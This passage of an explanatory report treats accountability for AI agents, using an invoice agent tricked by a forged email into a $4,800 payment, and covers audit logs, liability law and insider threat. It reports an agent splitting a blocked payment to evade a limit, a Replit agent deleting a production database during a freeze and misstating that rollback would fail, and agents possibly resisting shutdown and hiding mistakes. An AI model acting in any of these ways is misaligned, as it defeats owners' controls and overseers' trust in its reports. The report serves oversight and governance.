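All three could satisfy the catalogue's rule on what records must contain, because the commentary in STIGViewer's *Content of Audit Records* allows either a user identifier or a process identifier.

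If the agent used the manager's session, the investigator can conclude only that the payment came from someone or something with access to that session, which could be the manager, the agent or a thief. The manager can't use this entry to prove they didn't make the payment, and if they did make it, they can blame the agent.

If five programs share the service account, the entry can't be traced to a person. The investigator may still be able to identify which program acted by comparing the entry's timestamp with each program's own log, if all five kept logs and their clocks agree.

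Logging the payment under the agent's own account is much better. Unless someone stole the agent's credentials, the investigator can tell that the agent made the payment, not the manager or another program, and that it was using authority the manager had lent it. NIST recommends this arrangement, with each agent's identifier bound to the identity of the user or system operating it. But the entry doesn't show whether the manager asked for this payment, and the second inference now leads to software instead of a person who can explain what happened.

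*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* cites an industry survey in which only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor across all their environments. The paper suggests that accountability may therefore be absent in about three-quarters of deployments. That is too harsh, because the other 72% would include any organisation that could trace its agents everywhere except in one test system.

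### What a useful entry contains

To investigate the payment properly, the company needs at least five more pieces of information.

| Field | Example for the $4,800 payment | What the investigator can check |
|---|---|---|
| Delegation chain | Finance manager, then invoice agent | Who lent the authority, and where to revoke it |
| Model version | Version 4, in session 7,301 | Whether the fault arrived with a new model |
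| Instructions | "Pay today's bills", plus the company's standing instructions | Whether anyone asked for this payment |
| Inputs read | An email with new bank details, and the supplier's record | Where account number 7719 came from |
| Policy decision | Allowed, because the amount was under $5,000 and the account matched the supplier's record | Which rule let the payment through |

With similar entries for the agent's earlier steps, the investigator might find that the agent read the email at 13:58, changed the supplier's record at 14:01 and paid at 14:02. That would mean the rule compared the payment with a record the agent had just edited. The company would then know what to repair without having to establish the agent's reasons.

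*SARC* (2026), a framework for governing agents, requires each log entry to distinguish the agent that chose the action from the agent that called the tool, and to list the constraints the system actually evaluated, with their outcomes. A summary such as "the agent decided X" doesn't show whether someone delegated the decision or the agent made it by itself. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* lists more fields, including tool outputs and the state of the delegation chain at the time of the call. Neither list has a separate field for the model version.

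Leaving out one field can make a whole class of rules impossible to check. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, state this as a proposition. Let π be a rule that a machine can check, and L the log. If π depends on a field that is missing from every relevant entry, then

π(L) = ⊥,

where ⊥ means that nobody can decide from the log whether the agent complied. Suppose the company requires a telephone call before any payment to a changed account. If the log has no field for the call, a million entries won't show whether anyone made it.

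The log also has to include failed attempts. In an example from Nian and colleagues, an agent tries to send an email, is refused, changes the text and succeeds on the second attempt. An auditor who sees only the sent email can't tell whether the agent corrected a mistake or got around a rule. The invoice agent might try to pay $9,600, be blocked by the $5,000 limit and then make two payments of $4,800. A log of only accepted payments would show two ordinary transactions.

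Even a complete list of inputs shows only what the agent read, not which inputs influenced its actions. An engineer can test this by running the same model on the saved inputs several times with the forger's note and several times without it. If the agent changes the bank details only when the note is there, the note was very probably the cause. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* describes a system called PCAS that records which earlier steps each action depended on and lets engineers rerun selected steps. The test needs the same model version, which the supplier may have withdrawn before anyone investigates.

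### The agent's account of itself

Asking the agent why it made the payment isn't enough, as an incident in July 2025 shows. Jason Lemkin, who founded the software-business community SaaStr, was building an application with a coding agent from the company Replit. According to Fortune (2025), the agent deleted a live database during a freeze intended to prevent any changes. The database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

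When Lemkin questioned the agent, it said it had run unauthorized commands and panicked on seeing empty query results. It also said that a rollback, which restores an earlier version of the data, wouldn't work. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) quotes a post in which Lemkin wrote that "the rollback did work", while Fortune reports that he recovered the data manually. Either way, the agent was wrong about the rollback, which Lemkin could check, and he had no way to check its claim that it had panicked.

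The agent's statements were its own account of what happened. If the database server logged the agent's commands, those logs would show what it ran. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted production data and said the company was rolling out automatic separation between development and production databases, a fix that works whether or not anything like panic occurred.

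A clerk usually remembers what happened, though human testimony is also unreliable and people often invent reasons for what they did. An agent's explanation, however, is new text that the model generates from whatever is in its context when someone asks. If somebody has wiped the session, the model has only the log to work from. If the company has changed models, a different model writes the explanation. If the forger's email is still in the context, it can influence the explanation as it influenced the payment.

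Many models also write out their reasoning before they act. This text is better evidence than an explanation requested afterward, but it still does not reliably show what caused the action. In a common experiment, researchers add a hint to a question, confirm that it changed the model's answer, and then check whether the stated reasoning mentions the hint. The reasoning often omits it, although the rate varies widely between models and tasks.

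*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers log reasoning traces anyway, including rejected plans and the influence of retrieved information on decisions. Logging the text is sensible because it can give an investigator a lead. If the agent wrote "the supplier has changed banks" just before it edited the record, the investigator knows which email to open first. But a log can't directly capture how an email influenced a decision, and the rerun with and without the note measures that better. Booth and colleagues also ask how agents could log their "actions and intent" in a tamper-proof way, but a tamper-proof statement of intent can still be inaccurate.

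### Logs outside the agent's reach

An agent that can edit its own log can erase the evidence of a bad payment, whether a forger told it to or it was pursuing some aim of its own. NIST's catalogue includes controls for keeping records on a physically separate system, writing them to media that nobody can overwrite, and requiring two people to approve a deletion. The payment service or a gate in front of it should write the entries, and the agent shouldn't hold any credential that would let it change them.

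Cryptography can reveal tampering by people who do have access. In a hash chain, each entry eᵢ gets a digest that also covers the digest before it:

hᵢ = digest(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ).

If someone changes the $4,800 entry, its digest and all later ones no longer match. But someone who controls the whole log could recompute them, so the company should regularly send the latest digest to an outsider, such as its accountants. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) proposes anchoring the log to a blockchain for this purpose. It also points out that hash chains and similar methods long predate agents.

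Nian and colleagues rank log protection in four levels: none, append-only, hash-chained, and digitally signed. They report that a gate called Aegis produced signed and chained records for tool calls with a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds. A model takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond, so this delay is a poor reason to have no log. But Aegis recorded the immediate caller and the session, not the full delegation chain above them, so its records would identify the payment sub-agent more reliably than the manager.

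An intact chain can still contain a false entry, because the digests protect whatever the logging software wrote. An auditor also can't easily tell whether a missing step never happened or just wasn't recorded. Nian and colleagues suggest marking the start and end of each phase explicitly so that unfinished phases are easy to spot, but they consider the problem unsolved. For cases where there are no logs at all, they describe a way to attribute some of the output using statistical marks in the text that agents generate. With all identifying information removed, this method attributed 21.5% to 24.5% of the output to the right agent, compared with at most 4.2% for other methods. That is a good result for unlabeled text, but far too inaccurate to establish who sent the $4,800.

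*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* distinguishes *key-holder non-repudiation*, which proves that the holder of a key signed something, from *intent non-repudiation*, which would prove that a person understood and intended the particular effect. If the manager signs the instruction "pay today's bills", the signature doesn't prove that the manager intended a payment to account 7719. More cryptography can't prove it either, because the model interprets the instruction between the signature and the payment.

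The company could ask the manager to sign the exact payee and amount. The signature would establish that the manager consented to that payment, though a forger might have deceived the manager as well. Signing would also use up much of the time the agent was supposed to save, so the company might require it only for payments to new bank accounts.

### Horton and the charge against capabilities

Critics have long objected that capability systems can't record whom to blame, because a service that receives a valid token doesn't need to know who is presenting it. *Delegating Responsibility in Digital Systems* (Miller, Donnelley and Karp, 2007) said that nobody had yet refuted this criticism, and proposed a protocol called Horton to answer it. Horton places small intermediary programs between the objects in a capability system. These programs log who is responsible for each message, and the objects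 don't have to change.

The difficult case arises when one party passes access to another. Suppose the invoice agent wants the payment sub-agent to use the payment service. In Horton, this would take four steps:

1. The invoice agent's intermediary asks the payment service to create a separate access point for the sub-agent.
2. The service creates it, labels it with the sub-agent's identity, and seals it so that only the sub-agent can open it.
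3. The invoice agent's intermediary sends the sealed package to the sub-agent with the request.
4. The sub-agent's intermediary opens the package, using an exchange that works only if the package came from the payment service, and labels the connection with the service's identity.

The payment service then logs the sub-agent's name for everything that comes through the new access point. If the sub-agent misbehaves, the service can close that access point without affecting the invoice agent's access. The seal keeps the invoice agent from using the new access point and letting the sub-agent take the blame.

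This is a good reply to the charge that capabilities must hide who acted. It doesn't solve the problem for every token in use today, since a plain macaroon still works for whoever holds it. Horton assumes that the parties' earlier connections are already secure. The protocol also doesn't show the payment service whether the sub-agent is independent of the invoice agent or another name for the same agent, which is a problem when one program can create sub-agents at will.

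Miller, Donnelley and Karp deliberately left non-repudiation out of Horton. Each party keeps a log for its own use and could fill it with false entries, so the payment service can use Horton to decide whose access to cut off, but its log would be weak evidence in court. Horton also assumes that the objects grouped under an identity behave as that identity intends. An AI agent may not do what its owner intends, so the company can learn from Horton which agent to stop and still not know whether anyone intended the payment.

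### Logging duties in European law

The European Union's AI Act will make some logging compulsory, though later than planned. Article 12, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help to identify risks and substantial modifications, support monitoring once the system is on the market, and allow monitoring of its operation. Under Article 19, reproduced in the firm's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. BAUER GROUP's draft compliance guide, *Record-Keeping*, gives the same minimum for organisations that deploy these systems.

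In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act. The law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* that the main duties for high-risk systems now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, and from 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in regulated products. One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the first harmonised standard for high-risk systems appeared that month and the rest were still under development.

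The invoice agent probably isn't high-risk, because paying suppliers isn't among those fields. An agent that ranked the company's job applicants probably would be. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* argues that for high-risk agents, reconstructing the chain of authorisation becomes a legal obligation. That claim goes further than the general purposes in Article 12, which cover risks and monitoring but don't mention who authorised an action. A company could plausibly record every malfunction and still not know whom its agent was working for.

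American guidance for agents is also unfinished. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* is a project to adapt the control catalogue to AI, with separate versions planned for single agents and groups of agents. By late October 2026, NIST had posted an outline only for predictive AI.

### Privacy and volume

The inputs the agent read are the most useful field in the log and also the most intrusive. Suppliers' emails contain names, bank details and sometimes remarks about illness or debt that have nothing to do with the bill. A log of everything the agent reads gathers this material in one place, which makes it a target for thieves. A control in NIST's catalogue limits personal information in audit records to the elements identified in a privacy assessment. This conflicts with keeping complete inputs in case a forgery is discovered later.

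Storage is a smaller worry, at least for this company. If the agent handles 200 invoices a day, calls the model 20 times for each, and sends it about 120 kilobytes of text each time, the full log grows by 480 megabytes a day. Six months of that is about 88 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop. Using the log is harder, since nobody can read 4,000 model calls a day. Tracing causes through thousands of linked documents is also slow, especially if the company wants an answer before it releases a payment.

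*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* mentions logging high-risk actions in full and summarizing the rest. But the company may not know which actions were high-risk until afterwards. Opening a supplier's email looks harmless, but it is the step the investigator most needs to see.

A better compromise is to put only a digest of each email in the permanent log and keep the text in an encrypted store with a shorter retention period. The company can then delete the text without breaking the hash chain. Someone could work out an account number from a plain digest by trying every possible value, so the company should mix a secret random value into each digest. After the text is deleted, the investigator can use the digest to check whether a copy from the supplier or the forger is genuine, but can't recover the bank details from the digest alone.

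## Liability: tool, product or agent in law

The log can show that the invoice agent sent $4,800 to account 7719, but not who bears the loss. The forger owes the money but has probably disappeared. The company still owes the supplier, since paying a stranger doesn't normally discharge a debt. The company will therefore ask whether its bank, the vendor that sold the agent or the developer that trained the model has to share the loss. The answer depends partly on how the law classifies an AI agent, and courts classify things much as computer security does.

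### Three ways to assign a loss

| | Tool | Product | Employee or agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The user | The maker | The employer or principal |
| Main condition | The user acted through the tool, or used it carelessly | A defect caused a kind of harm that product law covers | The person acted within the scope of the job, or with authority |
| Control | The user directs each use | The maker fixes the design before sale | The employer may give orders, and the worker chooses how to carry them out |
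| Foresight | The user can predict what the tool will do | The maker can test for foreseeable uses | The employer can foresee the kinds of mistakes that workers make |
| Intention | Only the user's matters | Nobody's matters | The worker has intentions, which may differ from the employer's |

If a clerk mistypes an account number in a banking app, the company bears the loss as the app's user. If the app itself swaps two digits, it is defective. If the clerk believes a forged email and carelessly acts on it, harming someone, the company is liable as the employer, even if it hired and trained the clerk well.

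The invoice agent fits none of these columns. The company set the goal but not the steps, the vendor finished its software before the forger wrote the email, and the agent that chose the steps has no legal standing.

Product law would also do little to help the company, whatever the defect, because American courts generally refuse product claims for purely financial losses and leave them to the contract between buyer and seller. That contract may well cap what the vendor owes. The company is even less likely to recover the money from the bank. Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which governs most business transfers in the US, treats a payment order as the customer's own if the customer authorised it or is bound by it "under the law of agency". The company gave the agent working credentials for paying bills, so a court would probably regard the order as the company's.

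### The Restatement on computer programs

DeMott explains in *Agency Law in Cyberspace* that an agent has *actual authority* when it reasonably believes, from what the principal has conveyed, that the principal wants it to act. *Apparent authority* exists when a third party reasonably believes that the agent has authority and can trace that belief to something the principal did.

A credential proves little about authority in this sense, as a 2006 case shows. A man with an email address issued by a company called Recovery Express ordered scrap railcars from a railway. His cheque for $115,757.36 bounced, and the railway sued Recovery Express. The court ruled that an email address, like a business card, shows some association with a company but not the power to commit it to a purchase, since otherwise the night watchman could sign the same contracts as the president.

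These rules apply only to persons, including companies and governments. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American common law published in 2006, excludes software. Its commentary describes programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them" (quoted in Wu, 2026, *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*). A program can't be an agent or a principal because it can't hold rights or owe obligations. DeMott, who led the drafting of the Restatement, compares a so-called electronic agent to a typewriter or a fax machine.

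This classification exposes the user of an AI agent to more liability in contract. An employer can sometimes escape liability for a worker who was on a "frolic", meaning private business outside the job. DeMott says no equivalent defense exists for a malfunctioning program, even when it fails in a way that neither its designer nor its user expected. If the invoice agent orders 500 chairs, the company can't argue that the agent was acting for itself.

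In negligence cases, classifying software as a tool can help its user. An employer is liable for a clerk's carelessness even if the employer was careful, but the user of a tool is generally liable only if the user was at fault. A company that replaces its clerk with software may therefore owe less to the people its payments harm, if it chose and supervised the software with reasonable care. Powell expects autonomous systems to put pressure on the Restatement's definition of a person, and this difference in liability is one reason for that pressure.

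### A chatbot's promise and a program's knowledge

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) was an easy case that became famous for the airline's argument. Jake Moffatt needed a flight after a grandmother's death, and the airline's chatbot said that passengers could claim the reduced bereavement fare after travelling, which the airline's written policy did not allow. Air Canada argued before the British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including the chatbot.

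The tribunal took this to be an argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". It treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website, found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its answers accurate, and awarded C$650.88 in damages. The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions don't bind other courts. Its reasoning also leaves open what a company owes when the software errs despite reasonable care.

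*Quoine v. B2C2* raised the harder question of whose knowledge counts when programs make contracts with each other. B2C2 used a program to trade on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore. In April 2017, a fault on Quoine's side cut its platform off from outside prices. B2C2's program was set to offer ether at a fallback price of 10 bitcoin each, about 250 times the going rate, when the market had no other offers. Quoine's system bought at that price for some customers. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

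Quoine argued that the contracts rested on a mistake that B2C2 had known about. Singapore's highest court, the Court of Appeal, rejected this argument four to one in 2020. B2C2's program was deterministic, so the same inputs always produced the same output. The majority therefore looked to what the programmer knew, from when he wrote the program until the trades. He had not set the price to exploit someone else's mistake, so the contracts stood. Lord Mance, dissenting, would have asked what a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have thought. Such a trader would have recognised an obvious error at once.

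Neither approach fits the invoice agent well. Nobody wrote a rule for account 7719, so a court could not examine what a programmer thought about that payment. Suppose the real supplier had emailed that morning to warn that it had not changed banks. Agency law would normally impute the knowledge of a clerk who read the email to the company, but if only a tool processed it, no person at the company knew. Lord Mance's approach would handle this better, because a court could ask what a reasonable clerk with the same two emails would have concluded.

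The problem also arises outside contract law. The law firm Shumaker points out that many statutes impose liability according to what a person "knows" or "intends", and that courts may have to decide whose knowledge and intent to attach to an agent's acts.

### When the vendor is the agent

In *Mobley v. Workday*, "agent" refers to a company, Workday, which sells software that employers use to screen job applicants. According to Chang (2026), Mobley was rejected for every job he applied for, often within minutes and frequently before any human at the employer had opened his application. In February 2023 he sued Workday instead of the employers, under federal laws against race, age and disability discrimination.

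Those laws bind employers, and Workday argued that it wasn't one. But they define "employer" to include an employer's agents, as Maynard Nexsen's *Emerging Liability for AI-Driven Hiring Tools* explains. In July 2024, the court let the main claims continue on that basis. According to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed*, the court found it plausible that employers had delegated their traditional functions of rejecting and advancing candidates to Workday. In making that finding, the court gave heavy weight to the degree of automation and decision-making in Workday's software.

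This fits the Restatement, since Workday is a legal person and its software is the instrument it works through. A company that sells spreadsheets doesn't become an employer's agent when a recruiter uses one to sort a list. Under the court's reasoning, a vendor comes closer to being the employer's agent as its software takes over more of the hiring decision.

Mobley has not proved discrimination. In May 2025 the court preliminarily certified a nationwide group for the age claims. Chang says the group covers about 1.1 billion processed applications. Workday may later ask the court to reconsider the certification, as Akin Gump's *District Court Grants Preliminary Certification of Collective Action* notes. In January 2026 Workday argued that the age statute doesn't protect job applicants against practices that merely have unequal effects, HR Dive reports. The court ruled on parts of the complaint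 on 6 March, a ruling that Bussing sums up in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* as "not much, carry on".

The invoice company could try a similar argument against its vendor. If the vendor runs the AI agent on its own servers and the AI agent decides which bills to pay, the vendor is arguably the company's legal agent and owes it duties of care and loyalty. But the ruling was about discrimination statutes that define "employer" unusually broadly, and a software contract may disclaim any agency relationship.

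### A customer's login in the hands of software

In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, conversely, the vendor wants the user to count as the one who acted. Perplexity makes a web browser called Comet with an AI agent, the Assistant, that can shop on Amazon through a customer's account. According to ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026), the Assistant takes screenshots of the customer's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site.

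Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US anti-hacking statute, and California's equivalent. The CFAA covers anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorization. Amazon had told Perplexity to stop, but the customers had given the Assistant permission, so the courts had to decide whether the customers' permission was enough without Amazon's.

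Both companies argued by analogy. In a public statement quoted by CX Dive, Perplexity accused Amazon of denying customers the right "to have an assistant or an employee acting on your behalf". In court, according to Wu, it compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser filling in an address at checkout. Amazon pointed instead to food delivery apps, which operate openly and respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. At the appeal hearing, Judge Tung suggested that the user might be handing Perplexity a key and observed that "much of this case turns on the proper analogy", according to a report carried by Stockopedia.

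The district court accepted Amazon's view in March 2026. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that Judge Chesney relied on *Power Ventures*, a 2016 case in which a company needed permission from both Facebook and its users to enter Facebook through the users' accounts. The judge barred Perplexity's agents from Amazon's systems, but the Ninth Circuit suspended the order during the appeal.

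On 4 August the Ninth Circuit set the order aside. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes its central finding that the Assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The statute applies to "whoever" accesses a computer, and that word doesn't cover a tool. The requests to Amazon's servers also came from the customer's browser, not from Perplexity's servers. The customer, not Perplexity, had therefore accessed Amazon, so the court did not have to decide whether Perplexity had permission. The court also worried that Amazon's reading of the statute could make ordinary customers criminally liable for using an agent.

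Wu considers this a fragile basis because many agents now run on the vendor's machines. An agent that shops from a vendor's server does the same job for the same customer, yet a court could treat it differently. Wu would ask whom the agent was acting for. Courts would presume that a vendor inherits the customer's permission unless the platform shows that the vendor used the session for its own ends, such as collecting data for another product.

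That is a better test because it gives the same answer wherever the software runs. But Wu considers only two possible masters, the user and the vendor, and an agent taken over by a forger's text serves neither. The hijacked invoice agent, for example, might log in to a supplier's website and download price lists for the forger.

On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, according to FindLaw. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left the ruling in place on 10 September. The ruling concerned a preliminary injunction, so the lawsuit continues. The judges expressly left open tort claims and cases in which a developer has more control over its agent.

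Amazon has since turned to contract law. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. That accusation could matter a great deal because the ruling closely follows the technical record. Amazon also blocked Muse, Meta's personal agent, from its store, telling customers that an unauthorized agent violated the conditions they had accepted. The Ninth Circuit had noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms. The lawyer Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's article, asks where this leaves Perplexity's users, whom Amazon could now pursue instead.

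Perplexity chose not to send a label showing that an agent was in use, so the Assistant's requests looked like the customer's own. In OAuth's terms, the Assistant was impersonating the customer. A token with separate fields for customer and agent would let Amazon identify the agent, but it would not settle whether Amazon must give the agent access.

### Statutes that settle the point by rule

Legislators can assign responsibility without deciding what an AI agent is. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every US state has adopted, allows electronic agents to form a contract even if no individual knew of or reviewed their actions. It defines an electronic agent as a program or other automated means that acts "without review or action by an individual". Such an agent is not a person under the Act, and DeMott notes that the official commentary calls it a machine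 and a tool of its user.

The drafters expected software to stay within its programming, but they foresaw that it might one day act autonomously and left courts free to adapt the definition. Under a similar rule in the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, a contract can't fail solely because an electronic agent helped to form it, but this rule applies only if the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". If a forger has steered the agent, the parties will dispute whether its action is attributable to that person.

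California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, applies when a plaintiff alleges that AI caused harm. It bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" the AI from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. They can still raise other defences, such as disputing causation or foreseeability, or arguing that others were at fault. The statute would bar Air Canada's reported argument but would still allow Amazon's explanation that a misconfigured role caused the Kiro outage.

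AB 316 creates no new duty. If the company sues its vendor over the $4,800, the vendor can't defend itself by arguing that the agent acted autonomously. It can still blame the forger, and it can point out that the company let the agent edit bank details and then send payments to the edited account.

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) goes further for consumers. It will apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to put it into national law. It treats software as a product, and its recitals make clear that this includes AI systems. A court judging whether a product is defective must consider the product's ability to keep learning after sale. Claimants don't have to prove fault. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove the defect or its causal link to the damage, a court may presume it, so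 the maker of an AI system can't rely on the model being too hard to explain.

The invoice company would gain nothing from the directive, which compensates individuals for death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, and excludes property and data used only for professional purposes. The directive doesn't cover financial loss alone or discrimination, so it would not cover a claim like Mobley's either. The European Commission proposed a companion directive on fault-based claims involving AI but withdrew it in 2025.

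### Risky agents without intentions

Much of the law depends on intention, but Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue in *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024) that AI programs have none. If courts required intention, the people who deploy AI could escape liability for conduct that would be wrongful in a human. Ayres and Balkin would therefore apply objective standards, such as reasonable care or strict liability, to the people and companies behind the program, so that a company could not lower its duty of care by replacing a person with software.

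The attraction of this theory is that courts already know how to judge conduct without reading minds. In 1947, Judge Learned Hand proposed that a party is negligent if it omits a precaution that costs less than the harm it can be expected to prevent:

B < P × L,

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of the loss. Suppose one request in 100 to change bank details is forged, and a forgery costs $4,800 on average. The expected loss is $48 per request. A telephone call to the supplier costs perhaps $10 of a clerk's time, so a company that lets the agent skip the call is careless, whatever the agent "thought".

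Under this theory, the company would probably bear most of the $4,800 loss. The vendor might share the loss if it advertised the agent as safe for unsupervised payments and left out a simple check. The theory is weakest where no single party omitted an obvious precaution. Strict liability would cover those cases, but it would make someone who did nothing wrong pay. Ayres and Balkin's argument doesn't by itself determine whether that should be the developer, the vendor or the company.

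### Adapting agency law

Noam Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) uses agency law and the economics of principals and agents to identify problems that AI agents share with human ones, including hidden information, wide discretion and doubtful loyalty. Kolt argues that the usual remedies for these problems, such as bonuses, monitoring and punishment for disloyalty, work poorly for AI agents. Bonuses don't obviously motivate software, people can't keep up with its speed and scale, and its decisions are hard to interpret. He recommends building new technical and legal infrastructure around inclusivity, visibility and liability.

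*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) also starts from agency law, but treats it as a specification of harms to avoid and goals to meet. Engineers would meet the specification by their own methods, without trying to make software respond to incentives and penalties. An agent has to make its requests through application programming interfaces, which can limit its authority more firmly than a contract limits a clerk's. Desai and Riedl find that computer science has mostly neglected loyalty and conflicts of interest, and they want developers to cover both in the training that aligns models with human values. They also want agents to explain their actions in time for users to prevent or reverse them.

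Kolt's approach would help the company trace how the payment was misdirected and bring a claim, while Desai and Riedl's would help prevent the mistake. A payment service that accepted only independently confirmed accounts would have stopped the transfer. A duty of loyalty would have made little difference, because the agent was deceived, as even a loyal clerk might have been.

### Duties for the agent itself

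*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe et al., 2025) proposes that the law impose duties directly on AI agents, which wouldn't require giving them rights or full legal personality. Its main concern is an agent that does whatever its principal asks. A criminal who recruits human helpers has to find people willing to risk prison, and some refuse or go to the police, whereas an obedient AI agent would do neither. The paper therefore also proposes that developers design agents to refuse seriously illegal orders.

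A duty on the agent gives courts a standard for judging its conduct. If the invoice agent owed a duty of reasonable care, a court could find that it breached that duty and attribute the breach to the company, as it would with a careless clerk. This would close the gap the Restatement leaves in negligence cases. Ayres and Balkin reach nearly the same result by placing the duty on the company, without the odd step of declaring that a program has broken the law.

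The proposal works best when the principal is the wrongdoer. If the finance manager told the agent to pay a $4,800 bribe, a law-following agent would refuse. The proposal offers much less protection against a forged bill, because paying suppliers is lawful and the agent would have to detect the fraud before it could refuse.

### Whether sanctions can deter an AI agent

A duty normally comes with a sanction, which deters a calculating wrongdoer if

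q × S > g,

where q is the chance of being caught, S the cost of the sanction and g the gain. A clerk who considers stealing $4,800 and has a 10% chance of being caught will refrain if the sanction is worth more than $48,000 to avoid. Losing a career usually is. The inequality assumes that the same individual takes the gain and suffers the sanction, and minds suffering it.

An AI agent has no savings or liberty to lose, so it meets these conditions poorly. Shutting down the session that paid the forger does not penalize the nine other copies. Retraining changes how later versions behave, but this is more like repairing a product than deterring a wrongdoer.

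Deterrence isn't quite impossible, however. Models learn from human writing, so mentioning penalties in an agent's instructions may well make it more cautious, as the instruction to follow least privilege did in the tests by Parkinson and colleagues. But the wording would have this effect whether or not any penalty existed, and a forger could use threats too. A forged message saying "Late payment will bring legal action against your company" could make the agent less cautious. An agent that pursues a goal over many steps might also try to avoid being shut down, because a shutdown would keep it from finishing, but that would also give it a reason to hide its mistakes.

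In the $4,800 case, threatening the agent would have little effect. Fear of dismissal makes a clerk spend a tedious extra minute on the phone, but an agent doesn't skip the call out of boredom. If ordinary code requires the call, the agent can't skip it. For now, sanctions have to act on the people who can add that requirement. A rule that holds the company liable, or the vendor where it is at fault, gives them a reason to add it.

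### Giving the agent legal personality

Some scholars would make sanctions possible by giving AI agents something to lose. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue that sufficiently capable AI systems with goals of their own should have rights to hold property, make contracts and sue. They reason that a system without these rights has little to gain from cooperating with people, and that owning property would give it a stake in keeping its agreements. Their argument concerns systems more independent than an invoice agent. The "A-corp" in *How to Count AIs* is a more modest version, which borrows the form of a company and ultimately has a human principal.

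Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant made the standard objection to legal personhood for AI in *Of, for, and by the People* (2017). A purely synthetic person could shield the humans behind it from liability, and nobody would have an effective way to hold it to account. This objection doesn't depend on whether machines are conscious, since companies have legal personality without consciousness, but the wider debate often turns to what machines are like inside. *Tool or Colleague?*, an essay against personhood, describes supporters who point to the strange fluency of language models or to signs that they may be developing a "theory of mind" (the ability to understand why others act as they do), though neither trait would help a creditor collect a debt from an AI.

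If the invoice agent were a legal person with $10,000 in its own account, the company could sue it for the $4,800. But if the company had put up the $10,000, it would only be recovering its own money. The arrangement makes more sense when an agent harms someone other than its owner. Even then, an owner could give the agent $1,000, let it make payments of up to $5,000, and leave the victim of a $4,800 mistake $3,800 short. Lawmakers could require enough capital or insurance to cover such losses, or make the owner liable for the rest, but they could impose either requirement on the owner today without making the agent a legal person.

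## The insider: when the component itself may be the adversary

An owner who has to pay for an agent's mistakes will also want to know whether the agent might work against them. Employers have long had this worry about their staff, and call it *insider threat*. CISA's *Defining Insider Threats* describes an insider as "any person who has or had authorized access" to an organisation's resources, or knowledge of them. The threat is that the insider will use that access, "wittingly or unwittingly", to do harm. A clerk who sells supplier records is an insider threat, and so is one who emails them to the wrong address.

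### Access and intent

Some older definitions of an insider depended on intent. Slides from CERT, a security centre at Carnegie Mellon University (2011), define a *malicious insider* as someone who "intentionally exceeded or misused" their access. *Insider Threat or Insider Risk* (Theis, 2020), also from CERT, defines a broader term that covers access used "either maliciously or unintentionally". The definitions in NIST's *insider threat* glossary entry all include unwitting harm. A literature review by NPSA, the UK's National Protective Security Authority, found that most definitions of an insider concern access and don't mention malice.

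Access makes someone an insider, and intent only determines which kind, so the company can treat its AI invoice agent as an insider without establishing whether the agent has intentions. The word "person" is still an obstacle. One of Theis's headings reads "Insiders are humans with behaviors", and much of the field's practical advice depends on insiders being human. CISA updated its guide to insider threats in September 2026. According to SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026), the new material on AI covers its use to deceive employees but not AI agents that hold access themselves.

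### Three ways to lose $4,800

The invoice agent might send $4,800 to a stranger because it is a *faulty program* that misread an account number, a *deceived deputy* that acted on a forger's email, or a *disloyal component* that pursues an aim its users would reject.

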